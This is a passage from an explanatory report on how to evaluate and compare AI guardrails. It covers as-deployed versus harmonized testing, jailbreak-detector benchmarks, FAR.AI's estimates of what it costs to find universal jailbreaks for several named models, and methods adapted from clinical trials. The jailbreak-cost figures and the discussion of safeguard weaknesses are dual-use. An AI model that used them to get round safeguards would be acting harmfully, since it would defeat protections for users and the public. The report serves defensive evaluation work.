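The sample is too small to rank the systems precisely. Azure caught 33 of 68 failures, so the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 37% to 60%. The observed recall of five of the ten systems falls within that range. Le Jeune and colleagues themselves advise against using the dataset as a quantitative benchmark.

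The false-positive rates also have a problem that more data would not fix. In the safe set, the researchers checked only the chatbot's replies, reasoning that some of the users' messages were themselves problematic. But the users' messages are the same in both versions, so a guardrail that flagged a user's question could count as catching the unsafe conversation, while flagging the same question in the safe one would not count as a false positive. A product that screens users' messages would screen them in both cases, so its real false-positive rate could be higher than the table suggests. An as-deployed comparison can adapt its procedure to each guardrail, but it has to use the same configuration for safe and unsafe text.

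### Standardizing the test and leaving the product alone

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the nonprofit FAR.AI (2026) compared the safeguards of four leading AI models in July 2026. It ran the same attacks against each model under the same conditions, using several hundred thousand prompts in total. It left the developers' own protections in place, including safety training inside the main model and filters and monitors around it, so the results rank complete products rather than guardrails alone. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution with FAR.AI's co-founder Adam Gleave, says the test covers the safeguards that developers "actually ship".

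FAR.AI measured what it would cost an attacker with its tools to find a "universal jailbreak", meaning one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as chemical or cyber attacks.

| Model | Cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for one that worked in every domain, $24 for cyber alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found, estimated at more than $14,000 |
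| Claude Fable 5 | none found, estimated at more than $14,000 |

The costs for the weaker two come from jailbreaks that FAR.AI found, while the $14,000 is an estimated lower bound. The test therefore separates the top two from the bottom two by a wide margin but does not rank the top two against each other. FAR.AI calls its figures optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold. The cost of an attack also does not measure how the safeguards affect ordinary users. A developer could raise that cost by refusing many more harmless questions, so a buyer would also want to know the false-positive rate.

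Still, the leaderboard shows that as-deployed testing doesn't have to let each vendor set its own test conditions, which is a common complaint about it. FAR.AI standardized the attacks, the definition of success and the way it counted costs without having to give the four products the same filters or thresholds. Guardrail testers can likewise send every product the same documents and apply the same labels and rule for counting timeouts, while letting each product truncate or split the text in its own way.

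Some safeguards interfere with testing. If a product keeps banning testers' accounts, they spend less time looking for weaknesses and the results become erratic. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which describes how a developer might show that its safeguards are adequate, solves this by replacing bans with a time penalty. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds time to their score. A separate exercise determines how much time to add. Suppose testers need 10 hours to get past the other safeguards and would have lost four accounts on the way. If replacing an account takes three hours, their total is 10 + 4 × 3 = 22 hours. Without the penalty, the product would score only 10 hours and look weaker than a rival that takes 15 hours to get past but never bans anyone.

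### Four meanings of "as deployed"

Testers use the phrase for at least four different setups.

Customers who change nothing get the vendor's default. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a study of ways to judge whether a jailbreak has worked, used the flag from the default model in OpenAI's moderation service.

A documented configuration follows the vendor's instructions, such as Meta's recommendation to split long prompts into segments for Llama Prompt Guard 2. *What Counts as Attack Success?* left the list of hazard categories out of Llama Guard 3's official template, so its configuration was neither default nor documented. That may have suited the paper's purpose, but the result should not count as Llama Guard's as-deployed performance.

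A tuned configuration is the one a competent customer would choose after testing the guardrail on its own data. It might have a different threshold, a better way to split text or an extra retry.

In live production, the guardrail runs on current traffic, with real users reacting to its decisions.

The choice among these can matter more than the choice of guardrail. Suppose a small guard model has a 512-token limit, the documents are ten times that long, and 40% of threats are in the first 512 tokens. The model flags 80% of the threats it receives and 1% of harmless segments, with each result independent of the others. By default it checks only the first 512 tokens of each document, but the vendor recommends splitting documents into segments and checking them all. A customer who does this can also raise the threshold so that the model flags only 0.1% of harmless segments, but it then flags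 only 70% of the threats it receives. In production, 5% of documents time out and go through unchecked. The results below count a threat as caught only if the model flags the segment that contains it.

| Setup | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor default (truncated) | 32% | 1% |
| Documented (split) | 80% | 9.6% |
| Tuned (split, higher threshold) | 70% | 1% |
| Live production (tuned, with timeouts) | 66.5% | 0.9% |

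A hosted guardrail with 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would easily outperform this model at the vendor's default setting, but would do worse than this model once it was tuned. Anyone who reports an as-deployed result therefore has to specify which setup they mean.

The tuned configuration comes closest to the pragmatic attitude that Schwartz and Lellouch described in 1967, because they wanted each treatment to have the conditions that suited it best. A factory default is often only a vendor's guess about what unknown customers need. Live production is closer to the later idea of a trial under usual conditions. A team following the 1967 paper would tune each guardrail and then test it on a fresh sample of the company's own traffic.

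Tuning needs limits, or the guardrail that gets the most tuning will win. The team can allow the same number of hours for each product, give each the same practice examples, and keep the test texts separate from those examples. If the customer would spend only an afternoon on tuning, a product that needs a week to perform well should still get only an afternoon. For a small company that will never change the settings, the team should test the vendor default.

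Live production is the most realistic setup, but recall is hard to measure there. If one request in a thousand is unsafe, reviewers have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen requests to find 100 unsafe ones. Reading only the flagged requests takes much less work, but it measures only precision because it leaves out the unsafe requests the guardrail missed. Production data also comes too late for some decisions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* points out that a product team that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot, while a regulator cannot do this in the same way and often needs comparable public evidence before a system reaches users.

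### Unknown causes

The main objection to as-deployed comparisons is that they don't show what caused a difference in results. In *RealHarm*, for example, Le Jeune and colleagues tested general-purpose language models as moderators alongside the ten moderation systems. GPT-4o flagged 61 of the 68 unsafe conversations and five of the safe ones, while OpenAI's moderation service flagged eight unsafe conversations and no safe ones. But GPT-4o received whole conversations and a policy listing ten hazards, which the researchers had drawn up from the same incidents. The moderation service received single messages and applied OpenAI's own categories. The gap of 53 unsafe conversations could come from the model, the context or the policy, and the policy probably gave GPT-4o a considerable advantage.

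A company that could install either setup and accept GPT-4o's cost and delay can choose between them without knowing what causes the gain. If it plans to change the setup, however, it needs to know the cause. For example, if most of the gain comes from seeing the whole conversation, a cheaper model with the same context might do nearly as well. Two more runs would help identify the cause, one giving GPT-4o single messages and another giving it OpenAI's categories. Those runs would be harmonized comparisons, so this part of the objection is correct.

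Measuring a second outcome can sometimes separate two products that look the same on the first. *The Same Zero* (2026) compared two sets of defenses for AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. No attack succeeded against either set, but agents completed all 20 harmless tasks under one and none under the other. Even with so few tasks, the 95% confidence intervals for the completion rates are far apart, at 84% to 100% and 0% to 16%. A buyer would know which set to choose without learning how either worked.

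The causes still affect how long the result will last. The useful set relied on a gate that the agent's model could not influence, while the other relied on instructions that made the model behave cautiously. Changing the model could undo the effect of those instructions, and an as-deployed test of the old model would not reveal that risk.

### Products that change after the test

Hosted guardrails can change without notice, so a result from May might not describe the product in December. This objection applies to any test of a hosted service, including a harmonized one. A tester who gives OpenAI's classifier the same 512 tokens as a rival classifier is still calling whatever version OpenAI runs that day. Harmonized comparisons avoid the problem only when every guardrail has open weights, and such a test would exclude many of the products companies buy.

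The least a tester can do is date the result, as the researchers behind *What Counts as Attack Success?* did by recording that they accessed OpenAI's service in May 2026. A customer can go further and save a few hundred texts with their verdicts, then send them again every week. If an update changes the verdict on 1% of such texts, a set of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one changed verdict:

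1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

This assumes that the service otherwise gives the same verdict each time. If it does not, the customer first has to measure how often verdicts change by chance. If the service provides scores, comparing them can reveal smaller changes.

There are also more formal checks. *From Models to Services* lists 20 defenses against a provider that might be dishonest, but customers can deploy only six by themselves. One of them is model equality testing, a statistical check of whether a service's outputs match those of a reference model. A buyer of a closed guardrail usually has no reference copy, so it has to use the saved verdicts instead. These can show that the product has changed, but a few altered verdicts are not enough to tell whether it is now better or worse than its rival, so the team has to repeat the comparison to find out.

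## The case for comparing guardrails under the same conditions

A developer who learns that a rival's guardrail catches 12 percentage points more threats does not know what to fix. The rival may have a better guard model, a longer input limit, a lower threshold or a broader harm policy, and each would call for different work. Developers can use a harmonized comparison to tell these causes apart. Buyers who plan to reconfigure a guard model also need a harmonized comparison, because they should not choose a model for a threshold or template they will replace.

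Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, tested 15 defenses against jailbreaks, and two of their results show how much a threshold can hide. The figures below are for 376 jailbreaks and 10,327 harmless prompts. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. (The false-positive rates follow from the published recall and precision.)

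| Guardrail | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI (v2) | 55% | 1.5% | 0.77 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 7% | 0.1% | 0.91 |

Protect AI's detector has far higher recall. But OpenAI's scores separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts more reliably, so a customer who lowered its threshold could probably catch many more jailbreaks. AUC isn't enough to choose between them either, because it covers every possible threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless prompts. The customer needs to know each guardrail's recall at a false-positive rate the customer can accept.

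The common default threshold of 0.5 makes sense if a missed threat and a false alarm are equally bad and the model's probabilities are accurate for the customer's traffic, but few customers meet both conditions.

Publishing the settings also lets other people repeat the test. Zizzo and colleagues released their code and recorded which versions of Microsoft's and OpenAI's services they used, so anyone can check whether a service has changed since. Readers can also use the code to correct errors in the paper. It lists identical results for Microsoft's service on two sets of prompts. On one set, the stated recall and precision imply an accuracy of about 92%, but the paper reports 98.3%, so someone probably copied a row into the wrong table. A reader could rerun the test to find the missing figures if Microsoft still offers that version.

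### One deployment for every guardrail

*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren et al., 2026) introduced a guardrail for AI agents that runs on the server providing the agent's tools. It predicts what each action will lead to, withholds tools that could cause harm at the next step, and blocks actions with unsafe results. The researchers compared it with seven other guardrails, deploying them as uniformly as they could to make the comparison fair. Six of the seven checked the agent's run at every step and classified the current action as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3, which Meta designed for conversations, therefore performed the same task as guardrails built for agents.

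The seventh, RL-Guard, did not fit this scheme. Its critic model rejects risky actions and makes the agent try again, and RL-Guard normally also gives the agent hints for reflection. The researchers removed the hints so that no rival guardrail could interfere with the agent's reasoning, which meant they tested a version of RL-Guard that its developers had not designed.

The table gives some of the results on ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tasks. Safety is the share of tasks without an undetected risky outcome, and utility is the share that the agent completed successfully.

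| Guardrail | Safety, GPT-4o agent | Utility, GPT-4o agent | Safety, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent | Utility, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| AgentMonitor | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.28 |
| RL-Guard, without hints | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| SafeMCP | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, SafeMCP and RL-Guard are equally safe, and their utility differs by about four tasks, which the missing hints could easily explain. With GPT-4o, SafeMCP leads by 10 points in safety and 13 in utility, so the hints would have to be very effective to close the gap.

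The test conditions still differed in other ways. On ToolEmu, the researchers scored the six simpler guardrails on recorded runs but ran RL-Guard and SafeMCP live. This was reasonable, because a guardrail that can only stop a run doesn't affect anything before the stop, while RL-Guard and SafeMCP change what the agent does next. SafeMCP also had access to the full list of tools, and its training data used tools from ToolEmu, while Llama Guard had no such training. The researchers did keep the test instructions separate from the training data and found little overlap in wording. Uniform deployment rules out the possibility that SafeMCP won by checking the agent more often than its rivals did, but it doesn't establish that SafeMCP won because it predicts the results of actions.

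A developer can learn more from the tests in which Wang, Ren and colleagues compared SafeMCP with reduced versions of itself. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks, an agent running GPT-4o-mini scored 0.19 on the harmful tasks with the full SafeMCP in place (lower is better). Without the last stage of SafeMCP's training, which used reinforcement learning, that score rose to 0.36, while the score on harmless tasks stayed at 0.69. Only the training stage had changed, so this is good evidence that the stage is worth the extra training.

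### Pairs of texts that differ in one respect

In *Multi-Tier Edge Triage*, Broyde and Joshi (2026) made the test texts equal. They tested whether a small classifier on a hospital's own server could screen messages to a clinical assistant as well as a language model in the cloud. A poorly designed test set can make this screening look easier than it is. In ASQ-PHI, an existing set of clinical queries, those containing protected patient information averaged 156.7 characters and the others averaged 130.1. If the lengths in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of, say, 40 characters, a rule that flagged every query longer than 143 characters, regardless of content, would be right about 63% of the time.

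Broyde and Joshi therefore built 4,875 pairs, each with a violating text and a compliant text on the same topic and of nearly the same length. In their version of the privacy set, the two kinds of text average 156.7 and 158.1 characters. For one set of medical requests, they also made a harder version by banning words such as "without", "fake" and "safely" from both texts in each pair, so that guardrails could not use these words to identify the violating text.

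| Classifier | Accuracy, ordinary pairs | Accuracy, trigger words banned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, in the cloud | 93.6% | 89.5% |
| BGE-Large, 335 million parameters | 88.4% | 80.1% |
| MiniLM, 22.7 million parameters | 81.4% | 71.6% |
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 76.9% | 68.4% |

The cloud model's lead over BGE-Large grew from 5 points to 9, which suggests the smaller model had relied more on the trigger words. The harder pairs may also be less clear in other ways, since every classifier did worse on them.

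In these tests, the researchers kept BGE-Large's original weights and trained only a simple classifier on top. They then compared this with training the whole network, using another 1,000 texts based on four rules for a fictional health company. On identical data splits, full training raised BGE-Large's accuracy from 86.8% to 98.9%, close to the cloud model's 99.2%. A developer who saw only the 86.8% might have bought a bigger model when full training would have been enough.

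The comparison with the cloud model was less equal, because BGE-Large had trained on texts from the same set and Gemini had not. The comparison is fine for a hospital that would train its own classifier anyway, but it does not show that BGE-Large is as good as Gemini at recognizing violations in general.

Matching can also remove information that a guardrail could properly use. If messages with patient details are longer in a hospital's traffic, a classifier that uses length will do better there than on matched pairs. Matching one feature may also introduce another shortcut. In the privacy set, the violating queries came from ASQ-PHI while a language model wrote their compliant counterparts, so a classifier might learn to recognize the model's style. That probably did not matter much here, since a set of fixed patterns that detects only identifiers was 98.5% accurate. Broyde and Joshi also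 warn that clinical experts did not review all the generated texts.

### From common settings to recorded settings

Researchers who compare language models ran into similar problems earlier. By 2024, a public leaderboard gave Llama 3 8B a score of 60.2% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, while Meta reported 78.6%. The leaderboard measured the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, whereas Meta showed the model lettered options and had it pick one. The model was about level with the older Llama 2 13B on the leaderboard but 11 points ahead of it in Meta's results.

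*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard that fixed the wording of the prompts, the five worked examples before each question and a limit of 2,048 tokens. It allowed two question formats because weak models scored near chance with lettered options, while Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% with them and only 69.0% without. Every model takes each test in both formats and the better score counts, so the procedure is the same for all models even though the format that counts may differ.

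The standard is still in use. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) adopted it so that differences in scores could be attributed to training methods rather than the test setup. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a report on an openly documented training run, kept the better-of-two rule for most tasks. It compared its model with OLMo 2 1B, whose published results left out five of the ten tasks, and obtained the missing scores by running the standard test on the public model. *Olmo 3* (2025) introduced a larger suite of 43 tasks and held back four more benchmarks to check for overfitting.

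Some newer proposals ask researchers to record their settings without requiring them to use the same ones. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format for results from different testing tools, including the settings behind each score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) calls for similar disclosure of the software around an agent, noting that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a programming benchmark with a standard setup and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. Disclosure is easier to agree on than a common setup, especially for systems built in very different ways. Readers can use it to see which scores are comparable, but finding the cause of a difference still requires an equalized test.

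### When a vendor runs the test

Comparing guardrails under the same conditions is arguably fairer, because whoever runs an as-deployed test has to decide what each product's "own settings" are. If guardrails A and B from the earlier example were the same guard model at two thresholds, its F1 score on a balanced test would be 0.86 at one and 0.75 at the other. A vendor could tune one copy, leave the other at its default, and report an 11-point difference between two copies of the same model.

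Drug companies face a similar temptation when they pay for trials against a competitor. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. Two doctors rated the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials without seeing the drugs' names or doses, and 27 (90%) favored the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who had paid.

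Doses were one possible reason. Studies in the mid-1990s had found that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day and that higher doses added side effects but no benefit. Some competitors' trials still allowed up to 12 mg, while the manufacturer used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials. Olanzapine doses were often capped at 15 mg in trials, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Many trials took their dose ranges from the manufacturer's package insert, so a trial could follow a rival's instructions and still be unfair.

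Heres and colleagues stressed that they had no proof the doses changed the results, and later evidence suggests that doses were usually not the main problem. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics*, by some of the same researchers, pooled 78 blinded trials using outcomes chosen in advance. It found a significant effect of sponsorship in only one pairing, clozapine against risperidone, and no significant effect of dose overall. So much of the 90% probably came from what sponsors chose to emphasize in their abstracts. Dose could still matter for a particular drug. Most clozapine trials used low doses, but in the two where patients averaged more than 400 mg a day, clozapine beat risperidone. A fair guardrail test likewise needs reasonable thresholds for every product and a measure of success chosen in advance.

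Guardrail vendors also publish tests of their own products. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) is by researchers at Enkrypt AI, which sells guardrails. It tests 22 systems, including the company's hosted service. The table gives F1 scores for five of the systems on the study's five sets of attacks.

| Guardrail | SAGE | WildJailbreak | Long prompts | Advanced jailbreaks | XTRAM |
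|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enkrypt AI, hosted | 0.904 | 0.843 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.941 |
| NeMo Guardrails | 0.978 | 0.917 | 0.840 | 0.974 | 0.937 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 0.922 | 0.785 | 0.819 | 0.994 | 0.854 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.835 | 0.608 | 0.432 | 0.706 | 0.702 |
| Azure | 0.010 | 0.162 | 0.773 | 0.077 | 0.816 |

Enkrypt AI's service came first among all 22 systems on one set of attacks, the long prompts, and on none of the five sets of mostly harmless text. It trailed several rivals on SAGE, which some of the same researchers had created. These results are much more mixed than those Heres and colleagues found, and they are no grounds for accusing the company of bias. The perfect score on long prompts does come from a new set that the researchers assembled to exploit short input limits. Buyers with long documents have good reason to care about that weakness and should repeat the test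 on their own documents, but the result doesn't matter to buyers whose users write two-line questions.

The tester's choices affect the results for NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that can use different language models to judge text. Kumar and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o-mini, and it was among the best systems on most of the attacks. Zizzo and colleagues tested a modified version of one of its filters with the older Vicuna-13B, and it flagged more than 60% of the 10,327 harmless prompts in their set. The model, instructions and test prompts all differed, so readers can learn little about the toolkit itself from these two results.

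Zizzo and colleagues had a possible conflict of interest too, since they work for IBM and tested its Granite Guardian. The guardrail had the highest recall on that set, at 94%, but ranked eighth of 15 by F1 because it flagged many harmless prompts. Publishing an unflattering result is reassuring, but Heres and colleagues proposed a better safeguard for drug trials, which is to ask the competitor what dose to use. A guardrail tester could give every vendor the same description of the traffic and the same limit on false positives, ask each for a configuration before the test, and publish the replies.

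### No setting is neutral

Equal settings can be unfair as well. Heres and colleagues also criticized trials with fixed doses, because doctors normally adjust the dose to the patient. *Effectiveness of second generation antipsychotics*, a review of trials in clinical settings, raises a related problem with CATIE, a large American trial. The investigators put all the drugs in identical-looking capsules to hide which one a patient was taking, and each capsule held a quarter of that drug's maximum daily dose. Two capsules of one drug may not have been equivalent to two capsules of another. Using a threshold of 0.5 for two guard models has the same problem, because one model may give the same text a much higher score than the other does.

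A common template favors the model that was trained on it. Even small wording changes can also have a large effect on a language model that judges safety. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested one such judge with 12 versions of its instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's answers that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, and across the six models tested, most of the variation came from rewording alone. A tester who uses one version for every guardrail treats them equally, but a different version might have produced a different ranking.

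Equal input limits have a similar effect. In the earlier example, the small guard model reads only the first 512 tokens, which contain 40% of all threats, and flags 80% of the threats it receives. Suppose a rival accepts whole documents and flags 75%. A test that cuts every document to 512 tokens puts the small model ahead, with 32% of all threats caught against 30%. With whole documents, the small model still catches 32%, while the rival catches 75%.

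Supporters of harmonized comparisons can reply that a tester can try several values of a setting and report how much the result changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) did this with templates. It ran five guard models on 1,445 prompts under seven templates, six taken from existing guard models and one generic, and measured the gap between each model's best and worst accuracy.

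When someone is choosing between two guardrails, the range of the difference between them is more useful than the range for each one. Here are invented recalls for guard models X and Y, with thresholds set so that each flags 1% of safe texts.

| Template | Recall of X | Recall of Y | Lead of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's own for both | 84% | 70% | +14 |
| Y's own for both | 72% | 81% | −9 |
| Generic for both | 74% | 73% | +1 |
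| Each model's own | 84% | 81% | +3 |

Publishing only the first row would mislead buyers, even though the conditions were equal. The whole table shows that X's lead depends on the template, so a company that must use one template for every model should choose the template first. If X had led by 2 to 5 points in every row, the tester could have said with some confidence that X was better whatever the template.

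Testing every combination of settings takes many runs. Five models and seven templates already require 35, and adding three input limits and three harm policies would raise that to 315. The range of results also depends on which settings the tester includes, since one absurd template can make any model look unstable. Testers should vary the few settings most likely to matter, use only values that a customer might really use, and choose them before seeing the results. They can also follow the OLMES approach and let each guard model use the template that works best for it on separate practice examples.

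## The view that the claim should choose the design

On a third view, neither design is better in general, and testers should choose each setting to suit the claim they want to make. A company choosing a guardrail to use next month needs a different test from a developer checking whether a new training method helped.

Most studies mix the two designs. FAR.AI ran the same attacks against every model but left the developers' own filters in place. The SafeMCP study made most of the rival guardrails check an agent at every step but let each keep its own way of judging. Medicine offers no general rule for choosing between them. *Improving the relevance of randomised trials to primary care* (Forbes, Loudon and colleagues, 2019) says nobody knows whether making every part of a trial pragmatic makes its results more relevant to primary care.

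### Scoring a design one part at a time

PRECIS-2 is a scoring tool that helps medical researchers match a trial's design to its purpose. About 25 specialists developed the original PRECIS between 2005 and 2008. It had ten domains and no numerical scale, and users wanted clearer guidance. To revise it, Loudon, Treweek and colleagues surveyed researchers who had cited the original, held a meeting in Toronto, and tested drafts individually with 19 trialists (*The PRECIS-2 tool*, 2015).

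The new version has nine domains, each scored from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic). Investigators first decide whether to study if a treatment can work under ideal conditions or if it works under usual ones. They then score their planned design and change any choice that does not fit the purpose.

A score of 5 means that the trial closely matches the care in which people will use its results, not that it is a better trial than one that scores 1. A trial in a country's most specialized intensive care units can score 5 for setting if its results are meant for those units, but not if they are meant for every intensive care unit.

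Researchers also use the tool to check finished trials. In *Analysis of the characteristics and the degree of pragmatism exhibited by pragmatic-labelled trials* (2023), Saesen, Depreytere and colleagues found 42 trials of cancer treatments labelled "pragmatic". Three researchers scored each trial separately and then agreed on the final scores.

| Domain | What raters compare with ordinary care | Median score | Trials without a score |
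|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Which patients can take part | 3 | 0 |
| Recruitment | How much effort goes into finding them | 4 | 21 |
| Setting | Where the trial takes place | 4 | 0 |
| Organization | Staff, training and equipment | 2 | 4 |
| Flexibility of delivery | How freely doctors can adapt the treatment | 3.5 | 0 |
| Flexibility of adherence | How hard staff press patients to keep to it | 2 | 22 |
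| Follow-up | How closely staff monitor patients | 3 | 4 |
| Primary outcome | How much the main result matters to patients | 3 | 0 |
| Primary analysis | How much of the data counts | 4.5 | 4 |

The median trial averaged 3.13 across its domains, barely on the pragmatic side, and trial averages ranged from 1.57 to 4.44. Eleven trials took place at a single center and two used placebos. The main outcome was a surrogate, such as tumor response, in 26 trials and overall survival in only six. The raters left at least one domain blank for 24 of the 42 trials because the investigators had published too little detail.

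Saesen and colleagues compare this with a review of 28 lymphoma trials that were not labeled "pragmatic", whose median was slightly higher, at 3.5. Different people scored those trials and left out two domains, so the gap means little. In nine of the 42 cancer trials, "pragmatic" appeared only among the index terms, which are assigned by database staff rather than the investigators, and these trials scored as more explanatory than the rest. A reader who sees only the word "pragmatic" learns very little about how a trial was run, and "as deployed" may be no more informative about a guardrail test.

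An average near 3 can also come from a sensible mixture of explanatory and pragmatic choices. Checkley, Hossen and colleagues (2022), in *Facing the Realities of Pragmatic Design Choices in Environmental Health Studies*, surveyed 35 investigators on a trial that gave gas stoves and fuel to households in four countries. The investigators had designed the trial as explanatory, but their ratings averaged 3.2. Most rated the delivery of the stoves as explanatory, while two thirds of the ratings for outcomes, which included birth weight and severe pneumonia, were on the pragmatic side. The trial controlled the treatment strictly and measured outcomes that matter to families.

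### How far to trust the scores

PRECIS-2 scores depend partly on who gives them. *The PRECIS-2 tool has good interrater reliability and reasonable discriminant validity* (Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues, 2017) reports a test in which 19 raters scored up to 15 trial protocols each. It measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their disagreements are much larger than the differences between trials. For the ten trials that 12 raters scored, the coefficient was above 0.65 in seven domains, 0.60 for recruitment and 0.57 for adherence.

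This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the coefficients almost certainly describe the average of all the raters' scores. (One confidence interval, for seven raters, goes down to −0.54, which is impossible for a coefficient that describes a single rater.) If r is the coefficient for the average of k raters, the standard conversion to one rater is

r₁ = r / (k − (k − 1) × r)

The best result, 0.89 for eligibility, falls to 0.40 when converted from the average of 12 raters to a single rater, and the 0.57 for adherence falls to 0.10. One person's scores are therefore unreliable. Johnson, Neta and colleagues (2016), in *Use of PRECIS ratings in the National Institutes of Health*, report similarly low figures, from 0.05 to 0.31, for five trials with eight trained raters each. Most of those ratings were near the pragmatic end, so there was little real variation for the raters to agree on.

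It is also unclear how well the scores separate pragmatic trials from explanatory ones. In the 2017 study, two of the researchers sorted the 15 trials into those two groups by overall judgment, and the team tested how well each domain predicted the sorting. The AUC ranged from 0.57 for organization to 0.75 for primary outcome. With so few trials, every confidence interval included 0.5, which is no better than chance.

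Even the same person's scores change over time. In *Framing the conversation* (Lipman, Loudon and colleagues, 2017), five investigators rated their own trials twice, a little over a year apart. Of the 45 ratings, 24 changed, but only three did so because the trial had changed.

Investigators may also judge their own work too favorably. Loudon, Zwarenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Making clinical trials more relevant*, report that in an early test they rated their own trials as more pragmatic than outsiders did, perhaps because they knew the trials better. But Darker, Loudon and colleagues (2022), in *An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design*, intended their pilot trial of a stop-smoking program to be pragmatic, then scored it as more explanatory and concluded that a full trial would need a different design.

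Discussion seems to help scorers agree. In one team of seven described in the 2013 paper, the average standard deviation of the scores fell from 1.16 points to 0.61 after a day-long meeting. Guardrail testers should probably also use the scores to start an argument about the design, and publish the settings behind each score so that readers can disagree.

### The nine domains for guardrails

Norton and colleagues adapted PRECIS-2 for trials of ways to change what doctors do. The guardrail version below is this reference's own adaptation, and nobody has tested how consistently people score with it. A score of 5 means a close match with the customer's product.

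| PRECIS-2 domain | Guardrail counterpart | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Prompts admitted | Clear-cut cases under a policy that both guardrails cover | Everything the product would screen |
| Recruitment | Traffic source | Prompts written for the test | A random sample of the customer's traffic |
| Setting | Hosting | The tester's own hardware and fixed versions | The servers and service tier the customer would use |
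| Organization | Engineering effort | Specialists write custom code for the test | The customer's usual staff and hours |
| Flexibility of delivery | Freedom to tune | The tester fixes thresholds, templates and input limits | The customer sets up each guardrail as it sees fit |
| Flexibility of adherence | Error handling | The tester resends failed requests until a verdict arrives | The product's own rule for retries and failures |
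| Follow-up | Follow-up | One verdict per prompt | Ordinary logs of what users do next |
| Primary outcome | Outcome | Whether the guard model's label is correct | Whether a harmful answer reaches the user |
| Primary analysis | Analysis | Only prompts with a usable verdict from every guardrail | Every prompt, whatever happened to it |

FAR.AI's leaderboard would score about 5 for freedom to tune, because the developers' own protections stayed in place, but 1 for traffic source, because the testers supplied the attacks. That combination suits a claim about what an attack costs, but a claim about false alarms among ordinary users would need ordinary traffic.

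Of all the domains, adherence applies least well to guardrails. Patients decide whether to take their pills, and staff can encourage them, but a guardrail's timeout is not a choice. A small model on the customer's own server may almost never time out. Loudon and colleagues leave this domain blank for operations, because a patient who has consented has nothing left to adhere to. Testers can also leave it blank for a guardrail that always returns a verdict.

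Follow-up is a poor fit as well. Extra clinic visits make a drug trial more explanatory because they can change how patients behave, but extra logging doesn't affect a guardrail's verdict, so it doesn't make the test less realistic. Recruitment overlaps with eligibility because testers simply select prompts, while patients must also volunteer.

PRECIS-2 also assumes that one group of patients receives usual care. A comparison of two new guardrails has no such group, so testers should score each guardrail separately, as Loudon and colleagues recommend for trials of very different treatments. A shared score could hide that one product was tuned for a week and the other not at all. No PRECIS-2 domain covers attackers who adapt to the guardrail, so testers have to describe them separately.

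### Estimands

Two tests can both score 5 for analysis and still measure different things, because one product may block text after a timeout while the other lets it through. To avoid this ambiguity, testers can write down the estimand, the exact quantity they want to estimate.

The standard account is ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019). ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, writes common guidelines for drug regulators. Its estimands have five attributes:

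- the treatments under comparison
- the population of patients
- the variable, or outcome, for each patient
- the summary that compares the groups, such as a difference in averages
- the way of handling intercurrent events

An intercurrent event happens after treatment begins and changes what the outcome means or whether it exists. In a drug trial, it might be a patient's switch to another drug. For guardrails, it might be a truncated input, a timeout or an unreadable verdict. Intercurrent events differ from missing data. If the tester's laptop crashes before sending a prompt, the data are missing and the tester should send the prompt again. But the test has to account for a timeout that customers would also experience.

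ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events. The earlier example of the hosted guardrail shows how they differ. The guardrail timed out on 100 of 1,000 unsafe prompts and flagged 810 of the other 900.

With a treatment policy strategy, the team counts the final outcome, whether or not the event occurred. This matches the intention-to-treat analysis, so recall is again 81% or 91%, depending on the product's rule for timeouts.

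A composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. If success means a correct verdict within two seconds, every timeout counts as a failure, and recall is 81% under either product rule.

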